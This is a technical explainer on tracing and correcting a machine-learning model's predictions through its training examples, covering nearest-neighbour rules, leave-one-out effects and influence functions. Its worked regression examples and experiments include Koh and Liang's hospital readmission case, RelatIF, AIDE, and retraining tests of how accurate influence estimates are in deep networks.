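# Explaining and correcting a model's decisions through its training examples

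## What it means to explain a prediction by training examples

A machine-learning model learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer its makers want, called the label. For a model that assesses loans, the examples might be past applications labelled with the bank's decisions. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels, and the model can then make predictions for new inputs. Explanations of a prediction usually identify the parts of the input that counted most, such as the words of an email or the pixels of a photograph. An example-based explanation instead identifies the training examples that led to the prediction. If the bank's model turned down an application, for instance, the explanation would show the earlier applications behind that result. This also suggests a way to correct the model, since one can change those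 examples and see whether the prediction changes.

The idea is much older than today's large models. In the early 1950s, Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the labelled examples and gives a new case the label of the closest one. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with an unlimited supply of examples this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, concluded that in a sense the single nearest neighbour holds half of the information in the whole collection. Wilson (1972) analysed how the rule performs when someone first edits the stored examples, an early case of correcting a classifier through its data. Case-based reasoning, which Roger Schank and his students at Yale began to develop in the early 1980s, solves problems from precedent,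 much as a lawyer or a car mechanic does. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe its usual cycle, which is to retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the result as a new case. The retrieved case already explains the outcome. An ordinary neural network stores only numbers that all its training examples shaped together, so anyone who wants to explain its predictions by examples first has to work out which ones to name.

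### Training a very small model

Take a model with one adjustable number, w, which predicts y = wx. That number is the model's only parameter; a large language model has billions. The training set has three examples, each an input x with its answer y: A is (1, 1), B is (2, 2) and C is (10, 5). A loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the answers, and here the loss is the sum of the squared errors:

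$$L(w) = (1 - w)^2 + (2 - 2w)^2 + (5 - 10w)^2$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) defines training a deep network as finding the parameters that minimise the average loss over all examples. Every example therefore has some influence on the result.

Most training procedures find their way by the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The procedure computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For a straight line there is a shortcut, because one can solve directly for the point where the gradient is zero:

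$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 50}{1 + 4 + 100} = \frac{55}{105} \approx 0.524$$

At x = 2 the model therefore predicts about 1.05. Each example contributes a term to the gradient, and at this value of w the terms are about -0.95 for A, -3.81 for B and +4.76 for C. A and B alone would raise the slope and C alone would lower it, and training ends at this w because the three terms cancel.

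This model uses x unchanged. A neural network first passes x through several layers, which turn it into a long list of numbers called the representation, and then computes the answer from that list. Two photographs with few pixels in common can have nearby representations if the network has learned to treat them alike. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023), for example, takes representations from the next-to-last layer of a language model and averages them over the pieces of each text, which gives one list per text and makes texts easy to compare.

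### Three relations between an example and a prediction

In everyday talk, "this is the example behind the decision" can mean that the example resembles the input, that the model computes its decision from the example, or that the prediction would change if one removed the example and trained again. In the small regression, these three conditions don't always hold for the same example.

If we explain by resemblance, we choose B, whose input is exactly the x = 2 of the question. For richer inputs, the choice depends on where we measure distance. Poché and colleagues report the objection that distance between raw inputs describes the data but reveals little about the model, so later methods compare the model's representations, often those of the last hidden layer. These distances depend on the model, but they don't show whether an example influenced it. A photograph never used for training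 can be as close to the input as a training photograph, even though it had no effect on the parameters.

Computation is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour rule. Applied to the same three points, the rule returns B's answer, 2, so the prediction comes from B alone. In the regression, all three examples contribute. Bacha and George write the prediction of a linear model as a weighted sum of the training answers. For the line through the origin, the weight on example i at a new input x is x times x_i, divided by the sum of the squared training inputs. At x = 2, the terms in the sum are 0.02 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.95 for C. About nine-tenths of the prediction therefore comes from C, the example least similar to the input.

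Removal gives the leave-one-out effect, the change in a prediction when one training example is taken out and the model trained again. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who used it to diagnose regressions. Here are all three relations side by side:

| Example | Distance from x = 2 | Term in the prediction | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect |
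|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | 0.02 | 1.04 | -0.01 |
| B (2, 2) | 0 | 0.08 | 1.01 | -0.04 |
| C (10, 5) | 8 | 0.95 | 2.00 | +0.95 |

The perfect match is nearly irrelevant by the removal test. The distant C moves the prediction more than twenty times as far.

The row for C also shows that an example's term in the sum can differ from the effect of removing it. C adds 0.95 to the sum, but removing C and refitting the model raises the prediction by 0.95 (the equal sizes are a coincidence of these numbers). The prediction rises because the sum of squared inputs drops from 105 to 5, which increases the terms for A and B from a total of 0.10 to 2. A weighted sum describes the existing model, while a leave-one-out effect compares it with the model that training would have produced from the remaining data. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of a network that tells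 individual gorillas apart, likewise treats the two as separate families of method. Neither is the correct one in general, but a reader has to know which one produced a list of "most important" examples.

The influential example is not always the one that looks wrong. The fitted line misses B by 0.95 and C by only 0.24, because C pulls the line towards itself. Someone who looked for a bad example by the size of its error would pick B. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early methods for finding outliers picked the point with the largest error. Cook and Weisberg proved that, under other assumptions about how outliers arise, the most likely outlier may be a different point.

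Hammoudeh and Lowd define an example's leave-one-out effect on the loss as the loss without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive score means the example helped. If the right answer at x = 2 is 2, B scores +0.07 and C scores -0.91, so B improved the prediction slightly and C made it much worse. A different right answer would change these scores but not how much removing each example shifts the prediction.

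Leave-one-out is easy for a layperson to understand and applies to any kind of model, but it requires a lot of computation. Measuring the effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 trained models. Most modern training also involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data can disagree about a prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the uncertainty about one effect takes roughly four times as many models. Influence functions are appealing because they are formulas that estimate the effect without retraining.

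A more serious problem with removing examples one at a time is that it can understate the influence of examples that resemble each other. With a second copy of C in the training set, the prediction at x = 2 is 1.02. Deleting either copy changes it by only +0.02, because the other copy has almost the same effect on its own, but deleting both changes it by +0.98. Real data contain many near-copies, and related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) found this problem on 22 data sets, using models that add up many small decision trees. Leave-one-out found the single most influential example, as it must by definition, but did poorly at picking the most influential set.

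### Changing the examples

After using an explanation to identify examples, one can add a new example, or delete, relabel, reweight or rewrite an existing one. Reweighting changes how much an example counts but not its content, so deleting an example is the same as setting its weight to zero. Rewriting keeps the input and replaces the answer. For a classifier this is the same as relabelling, but for a language model it can mean writing a whole new response to the same question.

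The small regression shows how differently these edits act, and what else they disturb:

| Edit, followed by refitting | Prediction at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 5.24 |
| Add a second copy of B | 1.08 | 5.41 |
| Count C at one-tenth of its weight | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Add a new example (10, 10) | 1.51 | 7.56 |
| Delete C | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Relabel C from 5 to 10 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

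Adding another example with the right answer at the same input barely changes the prediction. Deleting C fixes it, but a large leave-one-out effect is not evidence that an example is wrong, so whether the deletion is a correction depends on C. If someone typed 5 where the record had 10, relabelling C fixes both the data and the model. If 5 was a sound measurement, deleting C makes the prediction good at x = 2 but wrong by 5 at x = 10, and the real fault is that no straight line through the origin fits the three points.

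Some systems let people make such edits. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes one, CINCER, which picks out a new example whose label looks suspicious, shows the user the training examples that most support the suspicion, and lets the user relabel the new example, the old ones or both. Another, HILDIF, asks the user whether the influence of certain texts on a prediction is justified. It then gives the texts the user approves of more weight by adding copies with synonyms swapped in.

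An edit can take effect in two ways. The model's owner can retrain the model, either from the beginning or by fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Or, if the model uses an exemplar database, a store of representations and labels that it looks up for each prediction, the owner only has to change an entry. For the three points above, a nearest-neighbour database gives 2 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 10. Deleting C changes only the answers for which C was the nearest entry, so the answer at x = 2 stays the same. Retraining can change every prediction. Editing the database is quicker and its effects are easier to predict, but it doesn't change the representation, so if the network places two kinds of case close together for a bad reason, they stay close together.

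### Spurious correlations and faithful explanations

Teso and colleagues illustrate a common fault with a photograph of a husky in snow, which a model classifies as a wolf because the wolves in its training pictures also stood in snow. The link between snow and the label "wolf" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but isn't what makes the label right. A model that relies on such a link can score well on test pictures from the same source, where the link also holds, and then fail elsewhere. Bacha and George mention a similar case, in which a model takes a cow for a camel because it stands in a desert and the cows in training mostly stood on grass.

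It is hard to tell from training examples which feature the model used. Suppose the explanation for classifying the husky as a wolf consists of five training pictures of wolves, all with snow, grey fur and pointed ears. A viewer who expects the model to recognise animals will think it used the fur and ears, even if it relied on the snow. Poché and colleagues give a simpler example. A person shown two things that are both red and round may think the model found them similar because of their colour, when it actually used their shape.

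The right repair also depends on why the model went wrong. In a second version of the husky case, from Teso and colleagues, the model goes wrong because a training picture has the wrong label, and the obvious repair is to correct it. In the snow version, every label is correct. Deleting one picture of a wolf in snow would probably change little, just as deleting one of two copies of C did, because the model would still learn to link snow with wolves from the others. The data lack pictures that contradict this link, such as wolves on grass or huskies in snow.

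An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the model's output, whether or not it looks plausible. Example B is a plausible explanation of the regression's prediction at x = 2 because it has the same input, but it is not a faithful one. For the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data, B is the complete and faithful explanation. So we can't tell whether an explanation is faithful from the example alone, without knowing how the model arrived at its output.

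Su and colleagues make this practical by treating an explanation as faithful to the extent that it includes all the examples that supported the prediction. They replace the last step of a neural network with a simple classifier, such as a nearest-neighbour rule, whose decisions depend on a known set of examples. Showing too few of those examples can still make the explanation unfaithful. If a rule takes the majority label of nine neighbours and the vote is five to four, the three closest may all belong to the losing side, and a user who sees only those three will find the decision absurd. Showing all nine solves this problem, but some classifiers draw on far more examples than anyone wants to read. Su and colleagues also note that their explanations are faithful to the substituted classifier and not to the original network, whose predictions can differ. Even a complete list of neighbours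 does not show which features, such as snow, made them neighbours.

### What caused an answer and what makes it true

For language models, the word "source" is ambiguous in another way. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it led the model to produce that output. If a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure is a corroborative source, whether or not it influenced the model or was even in the training data. A lawyer who checks a generated document against local law needs corroborative sources. An engineer who wants the model to stop repeating a falsehood needs contributive ones, because a reference work that refutes the falsehood doesn't show what to change in the training data.

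The training texts that state a fact are often not the ones that lead a model to predict it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that a traditional search by matching words was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their own method, which compares gradients, was better at finding passages that raise the model's probability of giving the answer. Many of the passages that raised this probability only mentioned a common name or strengthened the model's expectations about the type of answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on Wikipedia: only 19% of the sentences ranked as most influential for a fact mentioned both of the things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the two kinds of passages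 narrowed as the models grew and trained on more text.

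## Hospital readmission: tracing an error to four patients

Statisticians could estimate how removing one data point would change a model, without retraining it, long before machine learning researchers did. Louis Jaeckel and Frank Hampel developed influence functions in the early 1970s, and Cook and Weisberg applied them to regressions with as few as 24 data points. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the method to image classifiers and to data sets with tens of thousands of examples. In one experiment, a model that predicted hospital readmission kept making mistakes about children, and Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace one of these mistakes to four of about 20,000 patients.

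### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. It uses calculus to compute the effect of a very small change in the example's weight, then scales that effect up to a full deletion.

Let z be a training example, θ the list of the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on z. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). Now give z a little extra weight ε and train again:

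$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to -1/n deletes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

We don't know these parameters, but for a small ε they lie close to the old ones. Call the difference Δ. The gradient at a nearby point is roughly the old gradient plus Δ times the rate at which the gradient changes. For the average loss, that rate is the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this gives

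$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

The first term is zero, because training ended at θ̂. The term that contains both ε and Δ is a product of two small numbers, so the derivation drops it. What remains is Δ ≈ -εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). With ε = -1/n, and multiplied by the gradient of the loss on a test input, this becomes the estimated effect of deleting z:

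$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

As before, a positive value means z helped. The derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have.

The training gradient, on the right, gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, and large in directions where few other examples vary. The test gradient then gives the effect of that change on the prediction in question.

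Koh and Liang checked that each factor in the formula matters by leaving it out. They trained logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the part of the training gradient that depends on the error, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted. Without the inverse Hessian, it rated every 7 in the training set as helpful for recognising a 7 and every 1 as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that a search for similar images would never have found, because their shape was so different from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

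Inverting the Hessian of a model with millions of parameters takes far too much computation. Koh and Liang approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, once for each test input, and multiply the result by each training gradient. For logistic regression on 55,000 digits, their estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation over 100 images was 0.86, though later work has raised doubts about how accurate the estimates are for neural networks.

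### The estimate for three points

In the three-point regression, the average loss has a second derivative of 70 and C's gradient is 4.76, so the estimated change in w from deleting C is 4.76 / (3 × 70), or about 0.023. The prediction at x = 2 is 2w, so its estimated rise is 0.045, but the true rise is 0.95.

| Example deleted | Estimated change at x = 2 | True change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
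| A (1, 1) | -0.009 | -0.009 | 0.01 |
| B (2, 2) | -0.036 | -0.038 | 0.04 |
| C (10, 5) | +0.045 | +0.952 | 0.95 |

The formula is nearly right for A and B. Its estimate for C is too small by a factor of 21, although C still ranks first by a narrow margin. The error comes from the term dropped in the derivation, which matters for C because the movement Δ is not small. C supplies almost all of the curvature that holds the slope in place, and the formula wrongly includes that curvature even after C is removed. If we keep the dropped term, the answer is exactly 0.95.

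Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, correct the estimate for linear regression in general by dividing it by one minus the example's leverage. For a line through the origin, leverage is the square of the example's input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. C's leverage is 100/105, which gives the factor of 21. Hu and colleagues prove that, without this correction, the formula can fail to identify even the single most influential example.

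*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) describes an example's influence under squared error as the product of two numbers. One is how much the prediction responds to the example's label, and the other is the residual, which is how far that label lies from the model's output. At x = 2 the prediction moves by 0.19 for each unit of change in C's label, and C's residual is -0.24, so the formula gives -0.045 for extra weight on C and +0.045 for deleting it. The formula therefore treats deleting C as if someone had changed its label from 5 to 5.24, the value already on the line. This differs from actual deletion because a relabelled C would still pull the line toward 5.24 at x = 10, whereas a deleted C would no longer affect the fit.

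Influence is therefore also a poor predictor of what relabelling will do. Raising C's label from 5 to 10 changes the prediction by 5 × 0.19 = 0.95, whatever the residual was. Geertsema and Geertsema tested this on a model of Californian house prices by asking how its predictions would change if the capped values at the top of the range were 5% to 50% higher. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the results of refitting the model, estimates based on the response to the labels alone scored at least 0.98, while those based on influence scored at most 0.27.

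Three points are an extreme case. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing one example from a large data set is a small change, so the approximation should work there. But its accuracy depends on the number of features as well as the number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from several logistic regressions, one of which had 2,048 features and only 1,800 images. The standard formula usually underestimated the effect. Correcting each example's score for its leverage brought the estimates close to the true effect in nearly every case, with almost no extra computation.

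### Three readmitted children out of four

The hospital records describe diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), which uses the same source, counts 101,766 hospital stays in it. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on about 20,000 of the patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Each patient had 127 features, including age, length of stay and test results.

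Only 24 of these patients were children under 10, and 3 of the 24 had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang then created a fault by deleting the records of 20 children who had not returned. That left four children, three of them readmitted, so the readmission rate among children rose from one in eight to three in four. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. A similar fault can easily occur by accident, because hospitals serve different populations and a model trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

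An analyst who didn't know about the deletion might start with the model's coefficients, the weights it gives to the features. This would not have helped much, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. A coefficient shows how strongly a feature affects the prediction, but not how many patients its value depends on.

Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child at random and calculated the influence of every training patient on the model's loss for that child. The four children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted was strongly helpful and the other three were strongly harmful.

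The inverse Hessian explains why the gap was so wide. Among 20,000 patients, only these four had the child feature, so almost nothing else in the data constrained its coefficient. They are in the same position as C in the regression. The formula probably underestimated their effect too, and scoring them one at a time would not show how far the three readmitted children could substitute for one another. Neither error would matter much here, because the aim was only to find them.

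Knowing which patients were responsible still leaves open which of their 127 features was. For that, Koh and Liang used a second formula, which estimates what happens to the test loss if one changes a training example's input x by a small amount δ:

$$\text{change in test loss} \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \left[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\right] \delta$$

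The bracket replaces the training gradient with the rate at which that gradient changes as each feature changes, giving one number per feature. For the four children, these numbers showed that the child feature contributed significantly to their influence. Koh and Liang give no figures for the other features, so we can't tell how clearly it stood out. Still, this tells us more than most example-based explanations, which leave the viewer to guess what the examples have in common. It was possible because the features were named columns in a table, whereas for a photograph the same formula would give one number per pixel.

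The experiment is limited evidence because Koh and Liang planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they describe the scores for only one test child. They also reported no repair. Restoring the 20 missing children would be better than deleting the three that the scores mark as harmful, because deletion would throw away three correct records and leave one child to represent all the others. But a ranking of the training examples cannot include the missing children, so someone has to look at the four records, find a readmission rate of three in four implausible, and work out that data are missing.

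*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) repeated the experiment on the same hospital data with a different kind of model and a much larger group. The researchers created the opposite fault by removing all but 17 of the 169 readmitted patients in their forties, which lowered the readmission rate in the whole data set only slightly, from 10.7% to 10.0%. They then computed influence scores using test patients in their forties and averaged the scores within groups. As they expected, the remaining readmitted patients in this age group were the most helpful, which suggests that the data needed more of them. Group averages can therefore point to a shortage, provided that someone has already thought to divide the patients by age.

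### Dogs, fish and mislabelled email

Koh and Liang also used influence to compare two models that gave the same correct answer. Both had learned to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. One was Inception v3, a large neural network, with only its last layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which here compared photographs pixel by pixel.

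For a test photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly, the support vector machine behaved much like a softened nearest-neighbour rule. Training images far from the test image in pixel distance had almost no influence, while nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. In the neural network, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and images of either animal could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful images were of dogs. This makes sense because a classifier has to learn to tell dogs from fish, but a picture of a dog might baffle a user who asked why the model classified the photograph as a fish.

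The two models gave matching answers but clearly drew on their training data in different ways. Koh and Liang also conclude from the network's two most helpful images that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the scores only identify the two images, and people looking at them inferred that the stripes and colours mattered.

The email experiment included an actual correction. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails, flipped the spam label on a random 10% of them and trained logistic regression on the result. They then simulated a person who inspects some of the emails and corrects any wrong labels. No test set was available for choosing which emails to inspect first, so they ranked each email by its influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that email if it had not trained on it. A mislabelled email tends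 to score high because the other emails lead the model to predict a different label.

Over 40 repetitions, checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner, and improved accuracy on test emails faster, than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. In the three-point regression, ranking by self-influence would put C first, while ranking by training loss would put B first. Ranking by self-influence is a way to clean a data set, but it doesn't explain any particular prediction.

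### Why the same outliers keep coming back

A training example's gradient in the influence formula is the same for every test input. If that gradient is very large, usually because the model fits the example badly, the example gets a high score for many predictions, including ones it has little in common with. This makes influence useful for finding bad labels but causes trouble when explaining predictions to users.

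Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. They trained a neural network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, then used the influence function to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 results included only 4,869 different images. The network was unsure of many of these, giving the correct label an average probability of 0.51.

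One example is a model that guesses the language of a surname. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which are Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese. They were probably influential because the model got them wrong. Each was labelled "Russian", and the large error pushed the model strongly towards that answer for all sorts of names. This may well be an accurate account of training, but the user learns almost nothing about Vasyukov from it.

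Barshan and colleagues' remedy, RelatIF, asks a different question. Suppose that we may change the model only by a small fixed amount, through the weight of a single example. Which example would then change this prediction the most? The answer comes from dividing an example's influence by the size of its effect on the whole model:

$$\frac{\text{influence of } z \text{ on the test loss}}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}$$

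The denominator is the length of the change in parameters that z produces. Dividing by it leaves only the direction of the change, so an example scores high if it moves the parameters in the direction that matters for this test input. (RelatIF can't rank A, B and C in the three-point regression, because a single parameter can only increase or decrease, and their scores are therefore equal apart from the sign.) A second version divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself and gives similar results.

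For Vasyukov, RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov and other Russian names ending in "kov". For the photographs, it returned more than 26,000 different images, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability above 0.9. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test digits. Deleting the influence function's choice raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average. Deleting RelatIF's choice raised it by 0.0084, but changed the model's parameters only about a tenth as much. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of normalisation to a language model, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the rankings.

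Whether it is an improvement depends on who needs the explanation. A developer looking for bad data wants to see the outliers, as Barshan and colleagues acknowledge. A user may also need them if the input is unusual. For example, when a photograph shows both a dog and a fish, the best explanation of its classification may be a training photograph that shows both animals, and the model will probably have a high loss on that one as well.

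Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found benefits and drawbacks of this kind. On dog and fish photographs, RelatIF's examples were more similar to the input than the influence function's (0.76 against 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1), and explanations of different photographs overlapped much less. The drawbacks appeared when they planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages. One rule was that French messages were spam. They added 110 French messages, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate, so that a good explanation of a French message would include both messages that followed the rule and exceptions to it. RelatIF missed most of the exceptions because the model had a high loss on them.

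### Sorting influential examples into groups

The same researchers designed a method to avoid this problem. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, keep the ordinary influence scores but sort the examples by their label as well as their effect. If a model has classified a photograph as a dog, the four groups are:

| Group | Effect on the answer "dog" | Label of the training example |
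|---|---|---|
| Support | in favour | dog |
| Support by contrast | in favour | fish |
| Oppose | against | fish |
| Oppose by contrast | against | dog |

AIDE has a separate group for training images like the helpful dogs that looked odd in Koh and Liang's fish example. The groups shown to the user depend on the purpose. For a correct prediction, AIDE shows the two supporting groups; for an ambiguous one, "support" and "oppose"; and for a wrong one, all four.

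Within each group, AIDE keeps only the examples with unusually strong influence. From those, it chooses a few that are influential, similar to the input, and different from one another. An outlier can therefore appear only if it resembles the input. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) similarly limits repetition, for instance by choosing five varied documents from the hundred most influential.

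On the planted rules, AIDE found both the messages that followed a rule and those that broke it. The table gives the share of examples shown that were rule-followers, among those supporting the prediction, and then the share that were rule-breakers, among those opposing it:

| Planted rule | Influence function | RelatIF | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
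| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are legitimate | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.87 |

AIDE's lead over plain influence is large only for the second rule. The lead also depends partly on similarity, which Nematov and colleagues weighted four times as heavily as influence in the final choice. That weighting is reasonable if the aim is a readable explanation, but the examples shown are then not simply those with the greatest effect. The researchers tested AIDE only on two-class problems. All 33 volunteers who saw its explanations agreed that the contrasts helped, but the study did not compare AIDE with another method, and it recorded opinions about understanding without testing it.

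In the most interesting case, the model mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The dogs in the "support" group all appeared with people, and so did the fish in the "oppose" group, while the fish in "support by contrast" did not. Nematov and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to treat people as a sign of dogs. They then checked other photographs of misclassified fish and found people in those too. The contrast between the groups supports this guess better than similar dogs alone would have. The evidence would be stronger if they had added photographs of people with fish to the training data, retrained the model and found that the mistakes went away.

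## Retraining tests: does removing an influential example change the prediction?

To check an influence score, researchers delete the training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change in the test loss with the estimate. They repeat this for a number of examples and usually report the correlation between the estimated and actual changes, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated. A rank correlation compares only their order, which is enough for deciding which examples to show a user.

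Retraining without an example can start from the model's finished parameters (a warm start) or from its initial random parameters (a cold start). Koh and Liang used a warm start when they obtained their correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network, running each retraining for another 30,000 steps. A warm start saves time, but it also keeps the new model close to the old one, which suits a formula that assumes small changes. Most people want to know what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example, and a cold start answers that question.

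### Early failures in deep networks

Koh and Liang's network had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the warm-start test on larger ones. For each network they took two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a middling loss, and compared estimates with retraining for the 40 most influential training images. On handwritten digits, the rank correlations were much lower for the deeper networks:

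| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with a middling loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (about 2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LeNet (about 44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

These networks all used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. Without it, the smallest network's correlation on the highest-loss image dropped from 0.87 to 0.35. A crude approximation of the inverse Hessian can't fully explain this drop. Basu and colleagues also tested a tiny network that classified iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly, and the correlation still fell from 0.97 with weight decay to 0.51 without it. But some deep networks did better without weight decay on small colour photographs, and two test images per network is weak evidence for any single figure.

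Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. For two test photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. When they trained the original model a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.679. Extra training alone could therefore change the loss more than removing one photograph would, so the low correlations may reflect noise in the retraining as much as errors in the formula.

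### Why estimates and retrained models disagree

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but people usually stop training a neural network earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose we stop training the three-point regression at w = 0.4, short of its minimum at 0.524. The prediction at x = 2 is then 0.80. If we delete B and train to the end, the prediction rises to 1.01, so B seems to have been lowering it. But if we keep B and train to the end, the prediction rises to 1.05. The rise therefore comes from the additional training, and B actually increases the prediction by 0.04.

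The formula also requires a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. This condition is easy to break. If we replace w in the regression with the sum of two parameters, u + v, then raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The loss is flat in that direction, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Deep networks have many nearly flat directions, and some in which the loss curves downwards. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about -5 in one direction of an image classifier whose regularisation was only about 0.0001. A constant large enough to cancel the -5 would be far larger than much of the curvature that the formula is supposed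 to use.

Chance is a more awkward problem because it changes the retraining results themselves, so no estimate of influence can match every run. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured the actual leave-one-out effects of about 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 800 of letters, then repeated the measurements with different random starting parameters. Effects from different starts had an average correlation of only 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. The top tenth of examples in two runs overlapped by 19% for the digits and 12% for the letters, compared with 10% expected by chance.

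K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many models. Between two separate sets of 20 models, the correlation of the averaged leave-one-out effects reached 0.595 for the digits but stayed near zero for the letters. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so deleting one image probably had a very small effect that random variation could easily hide. Some simpler scores, such as the angle between two examples' gradients, were far more stable. But a stable score isn't necessarily accurate, since a method that ignored the model completely would give the same ranking every time.

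Individual effects are so small partly because training examples are redundant, as with the two copies of C. Removing a group produces a larger effect, which is easier to measure but harder to estimate. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* found that estimated and actual group effects correlated well on real data, even where the estimates were far too large or too small, but its theoretical analysis does not guarantee this in general.

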